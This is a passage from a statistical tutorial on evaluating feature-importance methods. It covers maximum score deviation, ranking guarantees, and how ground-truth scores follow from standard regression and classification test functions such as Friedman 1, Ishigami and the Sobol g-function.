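| Treatment | First feature | Null feature | Maximum deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the plain sum, 8 | 0.625 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Divide by the sum of absolute values, 12 | 0.417 | −0.167 | 0.167 |
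| Set negatives to zero, then divide by 10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Divide by the outcome variance, 12.5 | 0.40 | −0.16 | 0.16 |

The true share of the first feature is 0.50 in the first three rows and 0.40 in the last. Dividing by the plain sum makes the feature look more important than it is, and dividing by the absolute sum makes it look less important, even though the method estimated its importance exactly.

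Dividing the estimates by their plain sum is the riskiest choice. Estimates of 1, 0.5 and −1.4 add up to 0.1, so the first feature's share becomes 10. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen avoid this by dividing by the sum of absolute values, but they keep each estimate's sign so a negative estimate still counts as an error.

*MCIR* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an importance score based on information theory and sets negative estimates of its components to zero. When the true value can't be negative, this never moves an estimate further from it. But it removes the negative estimates that would be evidence of noise, and raises the scores of null features on average. If a null feature's score is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, its average after negative values are set to zero is $0.40\sigma$.

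Setting negative scores to zero before the comparison hides more error in some models than in others. XGBoost's total of 6.5 came partly from single-feature models that predicted worse than a constant, and zeroing their scores would have made those failures look like correct answers. Researchers who zero negative scores should therefore also report how often the scores were negative and by how much.

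### When a small deviation guarantees the right order

If the maximum deviation is below half the smallest gap between true scores, the method must rank all features correctly. The proof takes one line. Suppose that feature $i$ truly matters more than feature $j$. At worst, the method underestimates $i$ by $\Delta$ and overestimates $j$ by $\Delta$, so

$$\varphi_i - \varphi_j \ge (\psi_i - \Delta) - (\psi_j + \Delta) = (\psi_i - \psi_j) - 2\Delta.$$

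The right-hand side is positive whenever the true gap exceeds $2\Delta$. If that holds for the smallest gap, it holds for every pair.

In the five-feature example, the smallest gap is 0.05, between the third and fourth features, so the limit is 0.025. Method B has a maximum deviation of 0.03, just above the limit, and swaps these two features. A looser limit would not guarantee the correct ranking, because a method that scored the third feature 0.124 and the fourth 0.126 would reverse them with errors of only 0.026. A deviation above the limit does not always change the ranking, since method A has a maximum deviation of 0.30 and ranks every feature correctly.

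*A flexible model-free prediction-based framework for feature ranking* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2019) uses this argument to prove that, with enough data, a ranking of features by how well each one classifies on its own will match the population ranking with high probability. The condition can be demanding. In the paper's illustration of the true scores, the best classifiers for two features have error rates of 0.106 and 0.113, so the limit is half the difference, or 0.0035. Even with the best classifier already known, estimating one such error rate with a 95% margin of error of 0.0035 would take about 31,000 test rows.

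With two or more null features, the smallest gap is zero, so the guarantee for the whole ranking cannot apply. But the argument still works for individual pairs of features. Every driver will outrank every null if the maximum deviation is below half the weakest driver's true score. In the example that limit is 0.05, which method B meets, so it would get full marks on a test of whether it finds the four drivers.

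Sengupta and colleagues use the same reasoning to bound the number of mistakes, since only pairs with a true gap of at most $2\Delta$ can be reversed. For method B, $2\Delta$ is 0.06, and only one of the ten pairs is that close, so Kendall's correlation can't be below 0.8. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020) applies the idea to rankings of items that people compare. If every error is below half the $k$-th smallest gap, at most $k - 1$ pairs can be in the wrong order.

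These are worst-case results, and they assume that the errors of two features pull in opposite directions. A close pair often comes out right anyway. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives the chance of a swap, assuming normal noise, as the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $-\text{gap}/\text{noise}$. It checked this on 1,325 pairs of correlated features from six datasets:

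| Gap divided by noise | Pairs | Predicted swaps | Observed swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 674 | 40.1% | 18.0% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 261 | 22.7% | 22.9% |
| 1 to 1.28 | 99 | 12.7% | 15.1% |
| 1.28 to 1.96 | 63 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 1.96 to 3 | 115 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 3 or more | 113 | 0% | 0% |

The formula was accurate except for the closest pairs, where it predicted more than twice as many swaps as occurred. Swaps were very rare for pairs with a gap of at least twice the noise.

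Nobody can compute the maximum deviation on real data, but it can sometimes be bounded. *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels* (2019) shows that the error bound for each Sobol' index, a family that includes the total-order index, is proportional to the share of the output's standard deviation that the fitted model leaves unexplained. A sufficiently good fit therefore limits the errors of all the features together. But small errors in the scores don't imply a good fit, because different functions can have identical scores. With independent features of equal variance, $X_1 + X_2$ and $X_1 - X_2$ give both features the same importance, so a model that learned one when the truth was the other would have a maximum deviation of zero.

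### The effect of more features

The maximum tends to grow with the number of features even if each score is just as accurate as before, because every added feature is another chance of a large error. Suppose that each error is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, gives a bound for the expected maximum of $n$ such variables:

$$E[\max_i \varepsilon_i] \le \sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}.$$

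To derive it, take any $s > 0$. The exponential of $s$ times the maximum can't exceed the sum of the $n$ separate exponentials, each of which has an expected value of $e^{s^2\sigma^2/2}$. By Jensen's inequality, the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials, so

$$e^{s\,E[\max_i \varepsilon_i]} \le n\,e^{s^2\sigma^2/2}, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad E[\max_i \varepsilon_i] \le \frac{\ln n}{s} + \frac{s\sigma^2}{2}.$$

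Choosing $s = \sqrt{2\ln n}/\sigma$ makes the right-hand side as small as possible and gives the bound.

Maximum score deviation uses absolute errors. The largest absolute error among $p$ features is the largest of the $2p$ numbers $\varepsilon_j$ and $-\varepsilon_j$. These are not independent, but as Nobel notes, the bound doesn't require independence. Therefore

$$E[\Delta] \le \sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2p)}.$$

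The table gives this bound and the exact expected values for independent errors, all in units of $\sigma$:

| Features | Expected MAE | Expected maximum deviation | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.57 | 2.15 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 1.88 | 2.45 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 500 | 0.80 | 3.24 | 3.72 |

*upper and lower tails gaussian maxima* (2017) adds a lower limit on the maximum for independent errors. By its formula, the maximum is at least $1.7\sigma$ with 50 features and $2.6\sigma$ with 500, each with at least 95% probability. The maximum grows slowly, but enough to make a method tested on 500 features look about twice as inaccurate as the same method tested on five.

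Having more features also makes the right order harder to guarantee. If the smallest gap is 0.05 and there are five features, a $\sigma$ of 0.0116 is small enough to keep the expected maximum deviation within the limit of 0.025. With 50 features, the bound requires a $\sigma$ of 0.0082.

When scores are scaled to sum to 1, errors usually shrink as the number of features grows, because the average true score falls from 0.10 with ten features to 0.02 with 50. A deviation of 0.03 is therefore small with ten features but larger than the average score with 50.

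Averages also depend on the number of features. Suppose a method is off by 0.05 on each of five drivers and scores five nulls at exactly zero. The MAE is 0.025. Adding 40 more nulls, which the method also scores at zero, reduces the MAE to 0.005 and leaves the maximum at 0.05, although the method is no better at scoring drivers. Neither measure allows a fair comparison between simulations with different numbers of features.

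### One feature or one replication can decide the result

The maximum deviation depends only on the feature with the largest error. A method that is off by 0.10 on one of 50 features and exact on the rest has the same maximum deviation as one that is off by 0.10 on all 50, but their mean absolute errors (MAEs) are 0.002 and 0.10.

The feature with the noisiest score often determines the maximum deviation. *Approximating high-dimensional infinite-order U-statistics* (2019) discusses the same problem for simultaneous confidence intervals, where terms with a large variance can dominate a statistic based on a maximum, and divides each term by its standard deviation to correct it. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting* similarly offers a hyper-rectangle as a second confidence set, in addition to the ball. A researcher could divide each feature's error by the standard deviation of its score over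 the replications before taking the maximum. This would reveal errors too large to be noise, but it could also highlight a tiny error on a null feature whose score hardly varies, so the undivided maximum is better for judging practical harm.

"Worst case" is also ambiguous when a simulation has many replications. Suppose that a method scores two features in two replications, with these errors:

| | First feature | Second feature | Maximum deviation |
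|---|---|---|---|
| Replication 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| Replication 2 | −0.06 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

A researcher could report any of four numbers:

- 0.12, the worst error on any feature in any replication.
- 0.11, the average of the two maximum deviations.
- 0.08, the largest average absolute error of any one feature.
- 0.05, the largest error that remains after averaging each feature's scores over the replications.

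As with correlations, averaging the results from separate replications gives the error an analyst with one dataset should expect (0.11). Averaging the scores first gives a smaller error (0.05) because positive and negative errors cancel, leaving only systematic error. The worst error in any replication (0.12) has the same weakness as a maximum over many features, because it tends to rise with the number of replications.

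A high percentile avoids this and has a direct interpretation. If the maximum deviation is at most 0.04 in 95% of replications, then every true score is within 0.04 of its estimate in those replications. This is the simultaneous coverage that an $L_\infty$ ball is meant to provide.

Software also uses a maximum over features to decide when to stop calculating. Covert and colleagues suggest ending the random sampling for SAGE when the largest standard deviation of any feature's score is a small share, such as 1%, of the range between the highest and lowest scores. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen stopped when the largest recent fluctuation was at most 5% of the range, and they warn that this rule doesn't guarantee convergence. Both rules concern only the sampling, so a SAGE score can still converge to a value far from the true one if the fitted model is wrong.

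### What to report beside the maximum

A maximum deviation is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores, how negative scores were treated and how many features there were. It also helps to name the feature with the largest error and say whether its score was too high or too low. Overrating a null feature by 0.10 could lead a biologist to study an irrelevant gene, while underrating the strongest driver by the same amount may not affect her decisions. The feature with the largest error can differ between replications, so counting how often it was a driver, a proxy or a null is more informative than naming a single feature.

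Comparing the maximum deviation with the MAE or RMSE shows whether the other features have similar errors, and comparing it with half the smallest non-zero gap between true scores shows whether it is large enough to affect the order of the features.

Giving every feature an equal share is a useful baseline, especially in simulations with many features. Suppose ten drivers have true scores of 0.10 each and 40 nulls have zero. Equal shares of 0.02 have a maximum deviation of 0.08 and an MAE of 0.032. These errors are small even though equal shares don't distinguish drivers from nulls, so matching them is not evidence that a method can do so.

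## Choosing a regression model as ground truth

A simulation's result holds for the formula that generated the data, so a reader needs to know what that formula implies. Most studies with a numerical outcome use formulas from a small set. Some come from statistics and others from sensitivity analysis, the study of how a computer model's inputs affect its output. The true scores are rarely obvious from the formula, even when it is linear.

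### Coefficients are not importance scores

In a linear formula with independent features, feature $j$ contributes

$$\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j)$$

to the variance of the outcome, where $\beta_j$ is its coefficient. Under squared loss this is its marginal, conditional and Shapley score all at once. A feature with a coefficient of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 therefore scores $1^2 \times 3^2 = 9$. A feature with a coefficient of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 scores only 4. Units have the same effect. Recording height in centimetres instead of metres divides its coefficient by 100 and leaves its score alone.

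Under Verdinelli and Wasserman's axiom, a linear feature's score should equal its squared coefficient. These two features would then score 1 and 4, which reverses their order by variance contribution. The squared coefficient equals the variance contribution for every feature only if all the features have a variance of 1.

Equal coefficients don't make features equally important if their variances differ, which is easy to miss when a simulation mixes types of feature. A standard normal feature has a variance of 1, a feature spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 0.083, and a yes-or-no feature that is "yes" 5% of the time has a variance of 0.048. If all three have a coefficient of 1, the first contributes about 20 times as much variance to the outcome as the last. It is safer to choose the variance $c_j$ that each feature should contribute and then set $\beta_j = \sqrt{c_j/\mathrm{Var}(X_j)}$.

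### True scores of the usual formulas

Friedman 1, named after the statistician Jerome Friedman, is a standard test for regression methods:

$$Y = 10\sin(\pi X_1X_2) + 20(X_3-0.5)^2 + 10X_4 + 5X_5 + \varepsilon.$$

All features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and researchers usually add five or more null features. The terms with coefficients 20 and 5 contribute nearly equal amounts to the variance, 400/180 = 2.22 and 25/12 = 2.08, because $(X_3-0.5)^2$ never exceeds 0.25. The sine term contributes 11.19, of which $X_1$ and $X_2$ each explain 4.70 alone and their interaction explains the remaining 1.79.

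| Definition | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_4$ | $X_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 4.70 | 4.70 | 2.22 | 8.33 | 2.08 |
| Conditional | 6.49 | 6.49 | 2.22 | 8.33 | 2.08 |
| Shapley | 5.59 | 5.59 | 2.22 | 8.33 | 2.08 |

The three definitions rank the features in the same order, so the choice between them matters less here than usual. However, the near-tie between $X_3$ and $X_5$ is a problem for rank correlation. Suppose a method scores $X_1$ and $X_2$ very slightly apart, as any real method would, and gets everything else right. Its Spearman correlation over the five drivers is 0.97. If it also swaps the scores of $X_3$ and $X_5$, the correlation falls to 0.87, but the maximum deviation is only 0.14, or 0.6% of the variance that the formula contributes. A method that scored $X_4$ at 6.6 instead of 8.33 would make an error twelve times as large and still have a correlation of 0.97.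 Unless a method is very precise, its ordering of $X_3$ and $X_5$ is nearly random, which adds noise to any average of rank correlations.

The Ishigami function is the best-known test in sensitivity analysis:

$$Y = (1 + 0.1X_3^4)\sin X_1 + 7\sin^2 X_2,$$

with three independent features, uniform between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, and no noise. A feature's first-order index is its marginal score divided by the variance of the outcome, just as the total-order index is its conditional score on that scale. The closed formulas in *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels* give a variance of 13.84. $X_1$ alone accounts for 4.35 of it, $X_2$ alone for 6.13, and the interaction of $X_1$ with $X_3$ for 3.37. The resulting indices for $X_1$ match the 0.314 and 0.558 that *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) lists.

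| Definition | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Total-order index | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Shapley, as a share of the variance | 0.436 | 0.442 | 0.122 |

$X_2$ leads under the first definition and $X_1$ under the second, so the two sets of true scores have a Spearman correlation of only 0.5, and a correlation of 0.14 on Savage scores. Lo Piano, Lachi and colleagues (2026), in *An Adjusted Ersatz Discrepancy for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, report the same 0.14 for four of the five methods they tested against the total-order index. All four ranked $X_2$ first, and the paper doesn't count their disagreement with the index as an estimation error, since they target other definitions. One such definition measures how far the whole distribution of the outcome shifts once the feature is known, and it gives $X_2$ a score of 0.42 and $X_1$ a score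 of 0.26.

The conflict depends on the constant 7. If we call this constant $a$, $X_2$ contributes $a^2/8$ to the variance. $X_2$ ranks above $X_1$ on the first-order index once $a$ exceeds 5.9, and on the total-order index once $a$ exceeds 7.9. Both indices would give the same order with $a = 5.5$ or $a = 9$.

The Sobol g-function is a product with one factor per feature:

$$Y = \prod_j \frac{|4X_j-2|+a_j}{1+a_j},$$

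where each $X_j$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Every factor has a mean of 1 and a variance of

$$V_j = \frac{1}{3(1+a_j)^2},$$

so the researcher sets each feature's importance through its constant $a_j$, and a large constant makes the feature nearly irrelevant. The variance of the whole product is $V = \prod_j(1+V_j) - 1$. The first-order index is $V_j/V$, and the total-order index is $V_j\prod_{k\neq j}(1+V_k)/V$. A common choice has eight features with constants of 0, 1, 4.5, 9 and four times 99:

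| Definition | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_4$ | $X_5$ to $X_8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.716 | 0.179 | 0.024 | 0.007 | 0.0001 each |
| Total-order index | 0.787 | 0.242 | 0.034 | 0.010 | 0.0001 each |

Both indices rise with $V_j$, so they rank the features in the same order whatever the constants. Vannucci (2026), in *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data*, describes the last four features as variables that do not enter the data-generating mechanism. With constants of 99 they do enter it, but each explains only a hundredth of a percent of the variance. A researcher who copied the list of drivers from the formula would expect a method to find all four. It makes more sense to set a minimum score for counting a feature as a driver before running the test.

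Adding features to the g-function can also make interactions account for more of its variance. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) uses a version with 1,000 features and constants of $\sqrt{j-1}$, so that only a few features matter much. By the formulas above, this version's first-order indices add up to only about 0.35, compared with 0.93 for the eight-feature version. The rest of the variance comes from interactions, which a test of marginal scores would ignore.

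The product $Y = X_1X_2$ of two independent standard normal features is a pure interaction, with marginal scores of 0 and conditional scores of 1. But this depends on the input distribution as much as on the formula. If both features have a mean of 1 instead of 0, we can write them as $1 + Z_1$ and $1 + Z_2$, and the product becomes

$$1 + Z_1 + Z_2 + Z_1Z_2.$$

Now each feature has a marginal score of 1 and a conditional score of 2, and only a third of the variance comes from the interaction.

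A function by Bratley and Fox, which Lo Piano and colleagues include among their tests, shows the same thing on a larger scale. It multiplies eight factors of the form $|4X_j-2|$, so it is a g-function with every constant set to 0. Each feature has a first-order index of 0.04 and a total-order index of 0.28. Without the absolute values, the factors would average zero, so each first-order index would be 0 and each total-order index would be 1. In either version all eight features are equally important, so the researcher can measure the size of the errors but can't test whether a score ranks features correctly.

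### What makes a formula difficult

In a linear regression with independent features, a simple rule shows how hard a driver is to detect. Its estimated coefficient, divided by the standard error, is roughly

$$\sqrt{n \times \text{SNR} \times \text{share}},$$

where $n$ is the number of rows, SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, and the share is the feature's proportion of the variance that the formula contributes. Analysts commonly look for a ratio of at least 2.

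With ten standardised drivers, 200 rows and a signal-to-noise ratio of 4, equal coefficients give each driver a share of 10% and a ratio of 8.9, so almost any method should find all ten. If the coefficients instead fall in steps from 1.0 to 0.1, the weakest driver has a share of only 0.26% and a ratio of 1.4, and methods will often miss it. Equal coefficients leave no order to test, so a test of the order needs unequal ones, even though some drivers will then be hard to find.

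The signal-to-noise ratio also limits how well any model can predict. With a ratio of 4, the best possible model explains 4/5 of the variance. Friedman 1 with a noise variance of 1 has a ratio of 23.8, so a model could explain up to 96%. If the real data allow a model to explain only 20%, the matching ratio is 0.25. At that level, even the ten equal drivers would have coefficients only 2.2 times their standard errors. A method's success on Friedman 1 is therefore weak evidence that it would work on such data.

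Under squared loss, adding independent noise to the outcome leaves a feature's true score unchanged but lowers that score as a share of the outcome's variance. For example, adding noise to the Ishigami function at a signal-to-noise ratio of 4 lowers the total-order index of $X_1$ from 0.56 to 0.45. Vannucci avoids this by dividing by the variance of the formula's output without the noise.

With correlated features, the signal depends on the correlation too. Chang and Chen (2025), in *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings*, define the ratio for a linear formula as

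$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\beta^{\top}\Sigma\beta}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. For two standardised features with coefficients of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$, the numerator is $2 + 2\rho$. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 increases the signal from 2 to 3.8. A researcher who leaves the noise unchanged has then made the outcome easier to predict while trying to make the importance scores harder to estimate, and can't tell the two effects apart. Rescaling the noise at each level of correlation solves this.

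The effect of null features depends on the kind of test. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2022) describes a classification by Kucherenko and colleagues in which functions with a few important inputs and weak interactions are the easiest, and functions with strong interactions among many important inputs are the hardest. That ranking comes from a field where the analyst can usually run the function at any chosen point without noise, so an unimportant input does little harm. A model trained on a few hundred noisy rows can use each null feature to fit noise, so a large share of nulls probably makes the task harder.

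### Correlation changes the true scores

A researcher may want to know whether a method copes with correlated features, and so run the same formula at several levels of correlation. The formula stays the same but the true scores do not. For $Y = 2X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon$, with both features normal and of variance 1, the marginal scores are $(2+\rho)^2$ and $(1+2\rho)^2$, and the conditional scores are $4(1-\rho^2)$ and $1-\rho^2$. With two features, the Shapley score is the average of the marginal and the conditional one. Each cell gives the score of $X_1$ and then that of $X_2$:

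| Correlation | Marginal | Conditional | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.25 and 0 | 3 and 0.75 | 2.625 and 0.375 |
| 0 | 4 and 1 | 4 and 1 | 4 and 1 |
| 0.5 | 6.25 and 4 | 3 and 0.75 | 4.625 and 2.375 |
| 0.9 | 8.41 and 7.84 | 0.76 and 0.19 | 4.585 and 4.015 |

At a correlation of −0.5, $X_2$ has no marginal importance, because its own effect is cancelled by the opposite effect of $X_1$, which tends to be low when $X_2$ is high. At 0.9, the marginal scores are almost tied although one coefficient is twice the other. The conditional scores keep their ratio of 4 to 1 but shrink towards zero as the correlation gets stronger. LOCO is therefore correct to give $X_1$ a score 81% lower at a correlation of 0.9 than for independent features, but it would seem wrong to a researcher who calculated the truth once, for independent features, and reused it at every level. Only the permutation importance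 of the true function stays the same, at 8 for $X_1$ and 2 for $X_2$.

Correlated features can also make the intended truth ambiguous. In one of Vannucci's simulations, six independent background features feed into a seventh, and the outcome depends only on the seventh. Her estimator sets a feature to each of a series of values, averages the model's predictions over the observed values of the others, and measures how much that average varies. She argues that the background features should get values near zero, and they did. But each alone explains 12% of the variance that the formula contributes, so a researcher who used marginal scores as the truth would count all six near-zero values as errors. Vannucci points out that her estimator no longer estimates the classical first-order index when inputs are dependent.

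Its values are not shares of a whole either, because the seventh feature alone averaged 1.05 with boosted trees and 1.09 with a neural network. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) reports a similar result for a variant of the Ishigami function with correlated $X_1$ and $X_2$. The estimated classical indices summed to more than 1 for every tested value of $a$.

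### A formula can favour one kind of model

An importance score comes from a fitted model, and some models suit some formulas better than others. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* uses the term "approximation error" for the gap between the true formula and the best model in a family, which more data cannot reduce.

Friedman 1 gives a clear example. Suppose that an analyst fits a linear regression to unlimited data. The effect of $X_3$ is a symmetrical valley, so the best straight line through it is flat. The regression explains 72% of the variance of the outcome, which might look respectable in practice, and its LOCO scores are:

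| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_4$ | $X_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True conditional score | 6.49 | 6.49 | 2.22 | 8.33 | 2.08 |
| LOCO with a linear regression | 3.76 | 3.76 | 0 | 8.33 | 2.08 |

A test on this formula alone would suggest that LOCO misses a driver, but the linear regression causes the miss. On a linear formula, the same regression would give perfect scores, while a forest would have to approximate each slope with many small steps.

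Lo Piano and colleagues found a similar dependence when they estimated total-order indices by fitting a polynomial regression to 512 runs of each function. The mean absolute error was 0.001 on both the smooth Ishigami function and a function that is itself a polynomial. It was 0.130 on the Bratley–Fox product of absolute values, which has sharp corners that a polynomial cannot reproduce.

Vannucci compared three kinds of model on the Ishigami function, using 1,000 training rows and 500 replications. The average estimates of the first-order index were:

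| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| True index | 0.314 | 0.442 |
| Neural network | 0.324 | 0.464 |
| Boosted trees | 0.335 | 0.426 |
| Random forest | 0.432 | 0.380 |

Vannucci writes that all three models identify the correct ranking, but on average the forest reversed the top two features. The forest's settings may be partly responsible. With three features, it considered only one at each split, chosen at random, because the number was set to the square root of the total, rounded down.

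By these averages, the neural network came closest to the truth on the Ishigami function, the g-function and two other fixed functions. On one of those, which has 15 features, the forest gave the strongest feature a score of 0.22 when the true value was 0.13. But when Vannucci tested the models on a large set of randomly generated functions, boosted trees had the smallest error and the highest rank correlation, ahead of the neural network and the forest. From the four fixed functions alone, a reader would have concluded that neural networks were the better choice.

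### Randomly generated formulas

Becker (2020) proposed the remedy that Vannucci used. The researcher writes a program that generates test functions at random, with different numbers of inputs and different shapes, instead of picking a few. Becker calls this a metafunction and tuned it to resemble real models in the kinds of curve it contains and the proportion of inputs that matter. He used it to compare how well ten methods of sensitivity analysis separate important from unimportant inputs, with up to 100 inputs and 1,000 runs. On average, methods that sample the function directly did better than those that first fit a model to the results, but the model-fitting methods became competitive at about 10 to 20 runs per input.

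Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, a later version of their study of eight estimators of the total-order index, extended the recipe. They generate a function as follows:

1. Draw the number of features, from 3 to 100, and their distributions. The options are a uniform distribution, six other shapes, some of them heavily skewed, or a random mix of all seven.
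2. Assign each feature one of ten curves at random. They include a straight line, a cubic, a wave, a step and a flat line with no effect.
3. Multiply the curves together for 30% to 50% of all pairs of features and for 10% to 30% of all triples. With four features, this adds two or three pairs and one or two triples.
4. Draw a coefficient for every curve and every product. Most come from a narrow normal distribution and 30% from a much wider one, so a few terms dominate.
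5. Add everything up.

In a typical function of this kind, only 10% to 20% of the features have a total-order index above 0.05, and the first-order indices add up to about 0.8.

Puy and colleagues argued that, besides the function, a benchmark depends on the number of runs, how the researcher samples the inputs and the measure of success, and that earlier studies had fixed most of these by habit. So they drew eight settings at random for each of 18,432 simulations and measured how much each setting affected the results.

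Four of the eight estimators had a median correlation of about 0.9 with the true ranking, three had about 0.35, and one had about 0.2. With ten features or fewer, almost all the estimators had correlations above 0.7, and the weaker ones fell behind only when there were more features. A benchmark limited to the Ishigami function, with three features, and the usual g-function, with eight, could easily have failed to reveal the gap.

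Besides the choice of rank correlation, the distribution of the features affected the ranking accuracy of the four best estimators. It accounted for 10% to 20% of the variation, and accuracy dropped noticeably when the features were strongly skewed. The share of pairs and triples made no difference within the ranges tested.

The separate effects of the settings explained only about 45% to 70% of the variation in ranking accuracy, depending on the estimator. For the mean absolute error, they explained as little as 24%. The rest came from combinations of settings. For example, an estimator might do badly only when there are many features and few runs. Researchers who vary one setting at a time, as in most earlier studies, cannot detect these combined effects.

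Comparing methods on a single function is also risky. Lo Piano and colleagues generated 512 random functions and used them to compare the polynomial regression with a simpler statistic, which counts the empty cells in a gridded scatterplot of a feature against the outcome. On Savage scores, the median correlation with the true ranking was 0.98 for the regression and 0.91 to 0.92 for the statistic. But the statistic ranked the features better in 18% to 20% of the functions, so a researcher who picked one function at random would have had about a one-in-five chance of finding the weaker method ahead.

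### What random formulas leave out

The recipes draw every feature independently, so the data contain no proxies or suppressors. These benchmarks therefore do not test correlation among features, a main reason why methods for scoring fitted models disagree. They also add no noise to the outcome. A method can do well on thousands of random functions and still give a high score to a proxy, or to a null feature that happened to fit the noise in 200 rows.

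Randomly generating the test functions makes their true scores less certain. Puy and colleagues couldn't derive each function's true indices by hand, so they estimated them from a much larger sample with Jansen's estimator, which was also one of the eight under test. The large sample should keep the error small, but the remaining error could still hide differences between accurate methods. Some scores are hard to estimate even with a large sample. *Derivative based global sensitivity analysis and its entropic link* (2023) generated 1,000 random functions but gave each only three inputs, because the entropy-based scores it used are difficult to estimate in higher dimensions.

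This recipe doesn't need the approximation. Each term is a product of curves, each curve depends on a single feature, and the features are independent. A researcher can therefore split every curve into its mean and a deviation from the mean and multiply out, as in the example with $1 + Z_1$ and $1 + Z_2$. The resulting terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and the researcher can compute all the indices exactly from the mean and variance of each curve.

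Correlated features need another approach. One option is to split the features into separate blocks, as Yasenov and Adams-Cohen do, so that the true scores can still be computed, and then draw the coefficients, the correlations within each block and the noise level at random.

Someone still has to choose the types of function and the range of coefficients that the program draws from. Including more step functions and fewer waves would probably favour trees, and a wider spread of coefficients would make the top features easier to rank. The finding that interactions made no difference may also reflect these choices, since the features' separate effects explain about 80% of the variance in the simulation. An analyst also can't tell from an average over random functions how a method will do on her own problem, which may resemble the one case in five where the usual winner loses. Reporting the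 results separately for smooth and stepped functions, or for weak and strong interactions, would help her more than a single average.

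## Choosing a classification model as ground truth

Many outcomes are classes rather than numbers, such as whether a borrower defaults or a patient has a disease. To simulate such data, a researcher needs a rule that turns the formula into labels, and this rule affects the true scores as much as the formula does. The choice of loss also matters more than in regression, because a feature can be important under one common classification loss and have no importance under another.

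### Three ways to generate labels

A logistic model treats the value of the formula, $\eta(x)$, as the log-odds of class 1. The probability of class 1 is then

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta(x)}},$$

and the computer draws each label at random with that probability. A value of 0 gives an even chance, and a value of 2 gives 88%. This scheme permits every kind of true score, because the researcher knows $p(x)$ for every row. To get the best forecast from a group of features $S$, she averages $p(x)$ over the other features, given the values of those in $S$. She then calculates the expected loss of that forecast.

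The second scheme cuts the formula at a threshold, so that the label is 1 whenever $\eta(x)$ exceeds some constant. The labels contain no randomness, and a perfect model makes no errors. The true scores still exist, but they can differ a lot from those of the uncut formula. Let the label be 1 when $2X_1 + X_2 > 0$, with independent standard normal features:

| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical outcome, marginal or conditional | 4 | 1 |
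| Label, marginal, squared loss | 0.148 | 0.032 |
| Label, conditional, squared loss | 0.218 | 0.102 |
| Label, marginal or conditional, accuracy | 0.352 | 0.148 |

Before the cut, the formula is a sum with no interaction. After it, 28% of the label's variance comes from an interaction, because $X_2$ can change the label only when $X_1$ is fairly close to zero. $X_1$ is therefore 4.6 times as important as $X_2$ by the marginal definition but only 2.1 times by the conditional one. If the researcher adds random noise to the formula before cutting it, the labels become random again, and noise from the logistic distribution gives exactly the logistic model.

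In the third scheme, the researcher picks the class first and then draws the features from a distribution that depends on it, so that each class forms one or more clusters in feature space. The scikit-learn function make_classification, for example, places clusters at the corners of a hypercube and divides them among the classes. The user chooses how many features are informative, how many are redundant (combinations of the informative ones) and how many are noise.

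Such a generator lists the informative features but doesn't give their true scores, and even the list can be misleading. Suppose two features are labelled "informative" and the data form four round clusters of equal size, one at each corner of a square. The corners can be split evenly between two classes in three ways. In two of them, one feature separates the classes and the other is irrelevant. In the third, each class occupies two diagonally opposite corners, so neither feature helps on its own.

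Redundant features cause another problem. If the data include $R = X_1 + X_2$, any two of the three features determine the third, so all three have a conditional score of zero. Even a perfect LOCO would then appear to miss both informative features. Reyero Lobo and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others.

The researcher can recover true scores from clusters if she knows their distributions. With $\pi$ as the share of class 1, and $f_1$ and $f_0$ as the densities of the features in the two classes, Bayes' rule gives

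$$p(x) = \frac{\pi f_1(x)}{\pi f_1(x) + (1-\pi) f_0(x)}.$$

If each class is a single normal cluster, with centres $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the log-odds are linear in the features, with coefficients $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$. Features that are independent within each class are usually correlated overall, because they both depend on the class. If two such features each have variance 1 within each class and class means 2 apart, their overall correlation is 0.5 when the classes are equally common and 0.16 when one class makes up 5% of the rows.

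### The true score depends on the loss

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent and equal to 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let the probability of class 1 be:

| | $X_2 = 1$ | $X_2 = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1 = 1$ | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| $X_1 = 0$ | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The second feature, $X_2$, shifts the probability by 0.1 but never changes the best guess, which is class 1 when $X_1 = 1$ and class 0 otherwise. That guess is right 85% of the time with or without $X_2$, so the conditional importance of $X_2$ under accuracy is exactly 0.

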